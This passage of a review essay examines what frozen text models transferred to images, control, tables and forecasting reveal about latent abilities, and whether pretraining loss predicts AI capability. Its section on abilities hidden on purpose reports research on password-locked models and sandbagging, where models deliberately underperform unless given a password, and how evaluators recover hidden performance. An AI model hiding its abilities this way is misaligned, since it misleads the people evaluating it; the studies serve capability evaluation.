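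The architecture explanation predicts that replacing the pretrained weights with random ones will barely change the score. This is true of XOR, MNIST after tuning, and HalfCheetah in the control tasks, and partly true of CIFAR-10 and LaMo. It is false for CIFAR-10 processed pixel by pixel, where Rothermel and colleagues found a large advantage for text pretraining. The explanation also cannot account for cases where a frozen model works from a prompt alone, because untrained weights produce only noise without a trained interface.

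General computation best explains the results from those prompted models. GPT-3-family models continued patterns made of random tokens, PaLM did so with vectors that didn't represent any word, and Claude 3 Opus performed nearly as well as linear regression on newly generated numbers. None of these models could have relied on meaning or on memorised answers. Chinchilla's compression of images and sound also fits this explanation, since a small transformer trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do it.

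If transfer comes from general computation, better language models should also transfer more. This is mostly true of prompted models on patterns, forecasts and compression. But better models mostly have no advantage when layers are trained around them. LLaMA was no better than GPT-2 at control, and Qwen3 was not consistently better at forecasting. This may be because an interface trained on thousands of examples needs only simple features from the frozen part, which GPT-2 already has. If so, experiments with trained interfaces are a poor way to measure how much general computation a large model has learned.

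Some of the best-known results fit none of the three explanations. When a frozen model describes a photograph, answers a question about a gene or predicts income from columns named "age" and "education", much of its score comes from facts it learned from text. Speech is similar, because the encoder has already turned sound into something close to language and much of the remaining performance comes from the model's knowledge of English.

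The protein results don't yet show whether language pretraining helps, because GPT-2's small lead comes from one run and reprogrammed BERT has no random-weights control. The LLaMA block in image classifiers also lacks a proper random-weights control, and the classifiers do only slightly better with the block than without it, so there is little gain to explain.

### Better starting weights and reusable operations

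Even where pretraining helps, it may do so only by leaving the weights at a convenient scale. If so, random weights with the same statistics should help equally. They recover all of GPT-2's advantage on bit memory, most of it on ListOps and MNIST, and none of it on CIFAR-10. Shuffling the weights keeps nearly two thirds of the frozen text model's gain on faces, but less than a third of the CIFAR-100 gain from pretraining on brackets. Random weights matched to the statistics of a stack-trained model learn to follow chains of links somewhat better than ordinary random weights, but far less well than the trained weights. Scale therefore often explains part of the benefit, but rarely all of it. Most experiments lack this control, so we don't know how much scale contributed to their results.

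Easier optimisation is a broader version of the same idea. It fits Qwen3's time-series forecasts, where pretrained and random starts ended with similar errors but the pretrained one reached them sooner. It also fits the control results, where 80,000 extra training updates and a warm-up on patternless random tokens each improved the final score more than pretraining on Wikipedia did. It doesn't fit the failure of the queue, and it can't apply to prompted models, because prompting involves no optimisation.

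The explanation that fits the most cases is that pretraining teaches a few simple operations that are useful for many kinds of sequence, such as copying an earlier item, finding the earlier stretch most like the current one, and attending to the latest input. GPT-2 solved bit memory by finding the most similar string, and its Markov heads attend to the latest state. LLMTime forecasts seasonal data largely by repeating earlier cycles, and the pattern puzzles mostly require moving items from one position to another.

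The architecture explanation is then less of a rival explanation. Random transformers can already look items up in a list once their embeddings are trained, so these operations are easy for attention to express. Pretraining makes them ready to use, in a form that works reliably on new inputs. This can make a large difference. A standard transformer that Teney and colleagues trained to copy strings of up to ten tokens failed completely on longer ones, while text-davinci-003 copied far longer sequences of digits without error.

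Some evidence suggests that such operations are separable. Jiang and colleagues combined attention layers from a model trained to remove repeated items with feedforward layers from one trained on a cellular automaton. After further training on each of four algorithmic tasks, the hybrid averaged 89%, compared with 81% for the best single source and 57% for a random initialization. In another test, attention layers pretrained on copying improved list lookup by 80 points more when they were transferred without the same model's feedforward layers. If text models are similar, a frozen model's feedforward layers may hide some of what its attention layers could do on new data.

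This account predicts that transfer will be strongest where the answer resembles something earlier in the input, and weak otherwise. The image results fit this only partly. Pretraining on copied strings made a vision transformer worse at CIFAR-100, as expected if recognising a photograph involves little copying, but the account doesn't explain why pretraining on nested brackets helped. The table results fit better. With two columns, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like methods that copy from nearby examples, and it did badly once there were too many columns for such copying to work.

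## What transfer says about abilities that tests have not brought out

When a text model can classify photographs after someone trains a small interface for it, the ability can seem to have been there all along. That conclusion depends on an argument with four steps:

1. A frozen model with a small trained interface does a task unlike anything in its pretraining.
2. The interface is too small to hold the solution.
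3. So the frozen weights already held it.
4. So ordinary tests had underestimated the model.

The first step is true in many cases, at least if "does" means scoring well above chance, but the other three are weaker than they look.

### How much a small interface can hold

The usual support for step 2 is a count of trained weights, but that count depends on how the images are divided. For CIFAR-10 photographs split into patches, GPT-2 has about 107,000 trained weights, which sounds negligible. When the same photographs are entered pixel by pixel, it needs 1,024 position embeddings instead of 64, and the count rises to about 833,000.

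At the 0.41 bits per trained weight that Zhong and Andreas measured in random transformers, the interface's 833,000 weights could store about 340,000 bits, more than twice the roughly 133,000 needed for the labels of all 40,000 training images in the re-test. The interface probably doesn't store labels, since frozen GPT-2 never fitted more than about two thirds of its training images in the patch version, and stored labels wouldn't help with new photographs. Still, the interface's share of the whole model doesn't show how large it is compared with the solution, which is the comparison that matters.

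Researchers who study the inside of language models had met this problem before. They train a small network, called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal states. A high score may mean that the states contain the property, or only that the probe learned the task. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in the model can encode these labels in advance, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real and random scores selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, an older language model, in per cent:

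| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score nearly the same on the real task but differ greatly in how much they can learn by themselves. Even a probe with 10 hidden units learned most of an arbitrary list. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

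Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task may not resemble natural language much. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe was a set of trained vectors placed in front of frozen GPT-2's input. It scored 74.5% on random labels with the pretrained model, but barely beat always guessing the most common label when GPT-2's weights were random, so the pretrained model had apparently helped the vectors memorise the labels. A test with random labels therefore measures the interface and the model together, and it needs a random-weights control. Neither of the GPT-2 image papers reports a test with random labels.

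The fewer weights are trained, the stronger the evidence that the model already had the ability. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes updates, often smaller than a kilobyte, that perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, which can't hold much of a method for reasoning, so the model must have contained most of it already. However, this worked only for large models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the model already produces some of the time. GPT-2's pixel interface, by contrast, takes up about 1.7 million bytes at the same precision and is trained on labelled examples.

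### What a prompt can make fixed weights compute

Step 3 assumes that whatever the interface doesn't contain must have been in the weights. There is some theory on this for prefixes, which are trained vectors placed before the input at every layer of a frozen model. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that a prefix can do surprisingly little within one attention layer. If token i gives a share a_i of its attention to a one-vector prefix s, its attention to every other token j shrinks by the same factor, and the layer's output t_i changes accordingly:

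w′_ij = (1 − a_i) · w_ij

t′_i = a_i · W_V · s + (1 − a_i) · t_i

Here W_V is the matrix that produces the values. If 60% of a token's attention went to one word and 30% to another, the prefix might reduce these to 40% and 20%, but it can't reverse their order. It adds only a vector in a fixed direction to the output.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained on digit sequences:

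| Learned in pretraining | New task | With a prefix | With weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% | 85%, all weights |
| Sorting up or down, adding 1 or 2, mixed at random | Any one of the four on demand | 90–98% | High |
| The same four | Sorting upwards, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 92%, LoRA |

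The prefix could select a skill or combine two, but it couldn't create a new one. The last row is the most relevant to step 3, because a LoRA update with the same number of trained parameters as the prefix learned a task the model had never seen. Success with few trained weights therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. GPT-2's interface is also less restricted than a prefix, because training its input layer changes the vectors from which the first attention layer computes its queries and keys, and so can change which pixels attend to which.

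These were toy models, and Petrov and colleagues note that in a deeper network a prefix can affect the attention patterns of later layers. A follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov et al., 2024), proves that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. The two results are compatible because the proof relies on specially chosen frozen weights, while the earlier paper took the weights as given. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out that such a proof also doesn't show that training would find the prefix.

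Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They take a single attention layer with random weights and prove that it can approximate any function that doesn't change too abruptly, if it gets the right soft prompt (a series of input vectors that need not correspond to words). Their construction imitates an old statistical method, which predicts the value at a new point x by averaging known examples and giving nearer ones more weight:

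f(x) ≈ Σ y_i · exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²)

Here x_i and y_i are the known examples and h sets how quickly their influence fades. Attention is a weighted average of the same form, so Hsu and Lai can reproduce the formula by solving linear equations for the prompt vectors. The prompt then contains the solution, with one vector for each known example, and the random layer only makes the comparisons.

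Such prompts can get very long. For the smoothest functions the proof covers, the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2 + d)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary. Halving the error takes four times as many vectors when d is 2, and about 2,000 times as many when d is 20. A short prompt that brings out a complicated ability is therefore still good evidence that the weights contributed something.

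Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found that training can produce useful soft prompts for random networks in practice, though only for predicting coin flips. They also tested networks pretrained on coins of every possible bias. Six trained vectors made such a network predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and no sequence of six ordinary tokens did as well. But no prompt could prepare it for a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%, while training the weights could. A predictor of this kind settles on one bias as evidence accumulates, so a prompt strong enough to rule out the other biases also rules out one of these two.

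These results make ordinary text prompts much safer evidence of latent ability than soft prompts, which are trained vectors. A soft prompt can make even an untrained network perform well, but a text prompt can't get sensible output from one.

### A worked example: CIFAR-10 by pixel

The re-test of GPT-2 by Rothermel and colleagues lets us split one score into parts. On CIFAR-10 images given pixel by pixel, guessing gets 10% accuracy, a frozen, randomly initialized transformer gets 44.2%, frozen GPT-2 gets 54.7%, a transformer trained from scratch gets 62.0%, and a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 gets 67.8%.

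| Comparison | Gap in points | What gets the credit | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing and frozen random weights | 34.2 | The trained interface and the architecture together | How much belongs to each |
| Frozen random weights and frozen GPT-2 | 10.5 | Pretraining on text | Whether text taught useful operations or left the weights in a convenient form |
| Frozen GPT-2 and fully fine-tuned GPT-2 | 13.1 | Letting image training change the frozen weights | Whether the changes taught something or uncovered it |
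| Training from scratch and fully fine-tuned GPT-2 | 5.8 | Text as a starting point for training | What the weights could do before training |

The 54.7% result is weaker evidence of a hidden ability in vision than it might seem. It is 44.7 points above chance, but 34.2 of those points appear without any pretraining, so pretraining on text can account for less than a quarter of that margin.

Removing the transformer wouldn't split the 34.2 points any further, because without attention the output layer would receive only a single pixel. The random attention layers must therefore be combining information from the rest of the picture, and the trained interface must be arranging the pixels so that this works.

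Only the 10.5 points could count as latent ability. The scale of GPT-2's weights probably doesn't explain them, since giving random weights the same scale didn't help on this task. However, that control used an untuned learning rate, and nobody has tried shuffling the weights. Even if all 10.5 points reflect operations learned from text, those operations may have nothing to do with vision.

An evaluator who kept the weights frozen would underestimate what GPT-2 could be trained to do with photographs, missing 13.1 points that anyone with access to the weights could gain by training them. Roger and colleagues saw the same with time series, where pretraining sped up training much more when all the weights were trainable. Freezing is useful for finding out where an ability comes from, but it is a poor way to measure what a model could do with further training.

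### Exhibiting and possessing an ability

Step 4 depends on what counts as having an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it performs well on typical inputs, and as possessing it if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate like a professional, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary.

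By this definition, GPT-2 doesn't possess the ability to classify photographs. No known prompt brings it out, and training an interface on 40,000 labelled images is closer to supplying the ability than to eliciting it. Standard tests therefore did not underestimate GPT-2 in this respect. However, text-davinci-003 did possess the ability to continue patterns made of random tokens, because it could do so after seeing a few examples. A test of its knowledge or its prose would have missed this ability.

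The definition deliberately leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would produce. This can make it too narrow for safety questions, because if a few hours of training make a model dangerous, it matters little whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. The distinction matters more when only the developer can train the model, or when someone wants to know what text pretraining produces.

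### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows in advance whether GPT-2 has a latent ability to process photographs. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of code. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

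Recovery was worse when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues tried using answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations. The locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, recovered most of the coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

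Prompting was even less dependable. The version locked on MMLU had learned to answer badly even when the prompt included a correct worked example. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team hide models' abilities and another look for them. They found prompting unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration restored full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. Writing the first words of the answer for the model only partly recovers a hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

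A few hundred examples at most were enough to bring out abilities the models were known to have, whereas in the cross-modal experiments GPT-2's interface was trained on 40,000 images, which looks much more like teaching. But nobody checked how well GPT-2 would have done with a few hundred images, and naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than locked ones. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that their models had been trained to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out.

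The number of examples is therefore a clue but not a definition. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that neither accuracy nor the amount of data cleanly separates eliciting an ability from teaching it. It proposes measuring how much information training puts into the weights:

EDL = Σ −log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i) − Σ −log₂ p_final(y_i | x_i)

The first sum is the number of bits needed to encode each answer y_i using the model as it was before it trained on that answer, and the second is the number needed using the finished model. If training only selects something the model already does, the difference should be small compared with the complexity of the task. This measure would be a useful addition to the frozen-model experiments because it doesn't depend on how many weights were trainable.

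### How much elicitation adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the gains from methods that developers apply after pretraining. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the training compute needed to reach the same score without the method. Most of the methods they surveyed gave gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

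The last column of this table is an interpretation, not part of their results:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests | Mostly the existing weights |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | The existing weights, with more computation per answer |
| Training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Partly the tools |
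| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | The existing weights and a second model |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | New training, at about 10% of the original cost |

Only the first two rows come close to measuring latent ability. A model with a calculator can do sums it can't do alone, and the last method teaches the model new material. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers and have little confidence in any single one. The figures are also from 2023 or earlier. Developers now build instruction following, tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so the same methods would add less to a current model than they did to GPT-3.

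Since future methods may add more capability, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues reported that major developers planned to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous capabilities. They also criticised one such test, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, because weak demonstrations may not bring out everything a stronger model can do. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations of the task being tested. This advice fits the evidence from frozen models better than relying on prompts does.

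### Controls to run before calling an ability latent

An evaluator who suspects a latent ability could work through these checks, roughly in order of cost:

1. Try many prompts, with and without worked examples, on test items that are too new for the model to have memorised. If one works and doesn't contain the solution, the model possesses the ability and the remaining checks are mostly unnecessary.
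2. Fine-tune on 1, 4, 16, 64 and more correct demonstrations and report the whole curve. A jump after a handful followed by a plateau suggests elicitation, and a steady climb suggests teaching.
3. Give the same training to a model that should lack the ability, such as a much smaller one or an early checkpoint. If it improves just as much, the training probably taught the task.
4. Replace the pretrained weights with random ones of the same scale, and with shuffled ones, and tune the learning rate separately for each version.
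5. Train the same interface on random labels, with both pretrained and random weights, to see how much it can memorise.
6. Test on kinds of problem that the demonstrations didn't cover. An ability that was already there is more likely to carry over to them than one learned from a few examples.
7. If nothing has worked, train all the weights on the best demonstrations available before concluding that the model can't do the task.

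## What transfer says about forecasting AI capabilities

Forecasters trying to predict when AI will design proteins or run a warehouse robot have far more data on its progress with text than on its progress with either task. If training on text builds general computation, progress on text should predict progress in other fields, and one trend could cover many of them. Otherwise, each field needs its own forecast. Most of the frozen-model experiments test only whether transfer happens, but a forecaster also needs to know how quickly it grows as language models improve.

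### The scaling law for transfer

The most precise answer so far is the law that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to transfer from English to Python. With their constant filled in, it is

D_T = 19,000 · (D_F)^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python. For 40 million parameters (N) and 300,000 characters to fine-tune on (D_F), the two powers come to about 9.7 and 774. D_T is then about 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python the model trained on. The factor of about 1,000 given earlier comes from the paper's plot of the same case, so the law can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

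A model ten times larger gains 2.4 times as much from pretraining. Measured as a multiple of the Python data used for fine-tuning, the gain falls as that data grows, to 72 at 3 million characters and 11 at 30 million.

Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-3 with essentially no Python to learn from. They estimated that pretraining on text would help as much as about 370 million characters of Python, less than 2% of their Python dataset. Replacing half of the text with code in other programming languages raises the estimate to 4.1 billion. By their scaling law, a model pretrained only on text would have to be more than 500 times larger to gain as much. They call these estimates speculative because they are far outside the range of models and datasets tested. Still, the estimates suggest that pretraining helps much more when its data resemble the new task.

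Stray Python in the web text could have produced some of this apparent transfer. The larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. If the web text had contained that much Python, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount of Python data, but it increased by a factor of 4.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rest of the text.

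Python is also fairly close to English, since it contains English comments and names. All the weights were trainable too. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that the benefit of pretraining varied a lot across several datasets, but all of them were language.

Nobody seems to have fitted the law to non-text data. Rough estimates from control tasks ranged from a benefit equivalent to almost 20 times the data on Hopper to no benefit on HalfCheetah. Roger and colleagues used a single model size for time series, so their speed-ups can't show whether larger models transfer more. Forecasters most need the law's exponent on N, and the evidence for it is poor outside code.

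### One factor or many

A forecaster could also check, without studying mechanisms, whether models that are better at some tasks are better at most others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this for public language models and found that a single component explained about 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores. The benchmarks tested language, mathematics and code, so the result is weak evidence about tasks involving proteins or joint angles.

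The research organisation Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reference entry titled *Epoch AI* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method for scoring exams. In its usual form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_b · (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and a_b how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method gives every model a single capability number whether or not a single factor explains its scores. The index therefore assumes a general factor and can't be evidence for one.

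It is still useful for tracking progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Anyone who extrapolated from the older models would have expected less than half the progress that followed, because they would not have accounted for the change in how developers trained models.

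Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. A bigger problem for this question is that an index covers only what people choose to test. Anthropic has its own index, built from many internal benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Astra was well ahead of Fable in the humanoid robot test. The index comparison isn't quite fair to Astra, since Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and Astra at public ones, but a three-point difference doesn't show which model will control a robot better. Claude Opus 4.6, despite its general ability, was usually no better than a constant guess on tables with 16 or more columns.

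### Text prediction as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a simpler measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text before any further training. This can be reported as pretraining loss, which is the code length from the compression experiments averaged over tokens, or as perplexity, which is the exponential of that loss. Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

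Pachocki's argument resembles the general computation explanation. Pachocki writes that modern AI uses many methods, but that they are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, progress in prediction should improve nearly all AI capabilities.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on unseen code from its own codebase. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the annual decline at 0.022 until early 2026 and 0.156 since, about seven times faster.

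Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they don't say where the first limit should be.

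Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan is also a co-author of the scaling law for transfer, and so hardly a sceptic about loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The trouble is that developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 gives:

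| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

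The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

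Loss looks like a better predictor of the index if we take only Anthropic's 2026 models. For the seven with both figures published, including three internal ones, the correlation is −0.95. But both measures have improved steadily over time, which would make them correlate even if neither caused the other.

Separating loss from time takes a regression, and one exists for models with public weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released over 18 months and fitted

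index = a + b · log-perplexity + c · release date

The fit explains 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, the index rises by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the overall rate for the best open-weight models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress in these models isn't reflected in better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models, and it might not hold if labs had to rely on later training alone.

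The same data also give Pachocki some support. One objection to OpenAI's figures was that the company measured loss on code, which recent models have trained on more heavily. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the three were strongly correlated. Progress on one kind of text therefore seems to predict progress on others, although the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker.

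The relationship between loss and ability may not be stable either. 机器之心 reports that since early 2026, progress on the index has sped up much less than progress on OpenAI's loss. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we could not predict which abilities will arrive when. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Mowshowitz also notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal over those almost three years.

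Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit. Labs could easily make their loss look worse, and a cap on pretraining could push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming, in which a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. They still favour a limit, but they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a forecaster who tracked only perplexity would not predict it.

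All of these measurements are on text or code, so they can't show whether text prediction tracks ability on other kinds of data. Labs could test this at little expense by also measuring and publishing their models' loss on protein sequences, sensor readings and raw image bytes. The results would show whether loss on these data falls along with loss on text. For current models, they would not isolate what text contributes, because the training data probably include some of all three.

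### How the early predictions turned out

Lu and colleagues found that a larger frozen GPT-2 classified photographs better than a smaller one, and expected even larger models to do better still. That prediction has held up for prompted models. For frozen models with trained layers around them, it has held up on images but mostly not elsewhere.

Reid and colleagues' prediction that everyone should use a pretrained language model for offline reinforcement learning was less accurate. On the simulated bodies they tested, most of the gain disappeared with more random seeds, and pretraining on random Markov chains helped more than pretraining on Wikipedia. Something like their prediction did come true in robotics more broadly. OpenVLA, an open robot controller from 2024, was built from Llama 2 and pretrained image networks, then fine-tuned on recordings of robots. But such a controller receives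 camera images and instructions in words, so it can use what the language model learned about objects and requests, which is a different benefit from the one Reid and colleagues had in mind.

In the other fields, developers mostly went back to training on the data in question:

| Field | How strong systems work in 2026 | What text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Networks trained on protein sequences and structures | Descriptions, and answers to questions in words |
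| Tables | Transformers trained on synthetic tables, such as TabPFN-3 | The meaning of column names and text cells |
| Forecasting | Transformers trained on time series, such as TimesFM 3.0 | No clear benefit for the numbers themselves |
| Robots | Controllers trained on robot data, and general-purpose models that write code | Instructions, planning and programming |

The transformer and pretraining on large datasets spread to all of these fields, but weights trained on text mostly did not. Someone who took the GPT-2 results in 2021 as a sign that one architecture would work almost everywhere would have forecast the next five years quite well, unlike someone who expected better text models to also improve protein and table prediction.

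Progress on text can also reach these fields through tools. A language model that can't predict from a wide table by itself can write a program that runs XGBoost, and one that can't drive a robot's joints can supervise a controller that does. Progress in language and code should therefore count for more in forecasts for systems with tools than in forecasts for what a model can do with raw data by itself.

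### How far to move on a new result

Suppose a new paper reports that a frozen language model matches specialised methods on, say, seismic data. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance that progress on text predicts progress in that field can update with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds · P(result if it does) / P(result if it doesn't)

The last fraction is what matters, and it is close to one for a headline claim alone, because weak baselines also produce such claims. Several of the best-known claims, including GPT-2's tie with fully trained transformers and TabuLa-8B's lead on tables, shrank or vanished when researchers re-tested them. Researchers probably pick doubtful claims to re-test, so claims of this kind may hold up better overall.

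The factors below are rough judgements based on how the cases turned out:

| What the experiment shows | Factor | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen model matches published specialists, with no controls | 1.2 | 34% |
| It also beats random weights of the same scale, with every learning rate tuned | 2 | 46% |
| Its lead over such random weights grows across several sizes of language model | 5 | 68% |
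| Its lead disappears under those controls | 0.5 | 18% |

The third row should get the largest factor because it measures a trend, and forecasts extrapolate trends. The random networks have to increase in size along with the pretrained ones, because Li and colleagues found that random protein models also improve with size on some tasks. No frozen-model experiment has yet made this comparison with tuned learning rates and several seeds at each size.

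If the researchers tried only one prompt or one way of feeding the data to the model, a failure should change the forecast less than the last row suggests, because better elicitation often reveals more capability.

A transfer result should also change forecasts mostly within the field of the experiment. The benefit of pretraining on text varied widely even between simulated bodies in the same collection of control tasks, so a good result on seismic data is hardly a reason to change a forecast about proteins.
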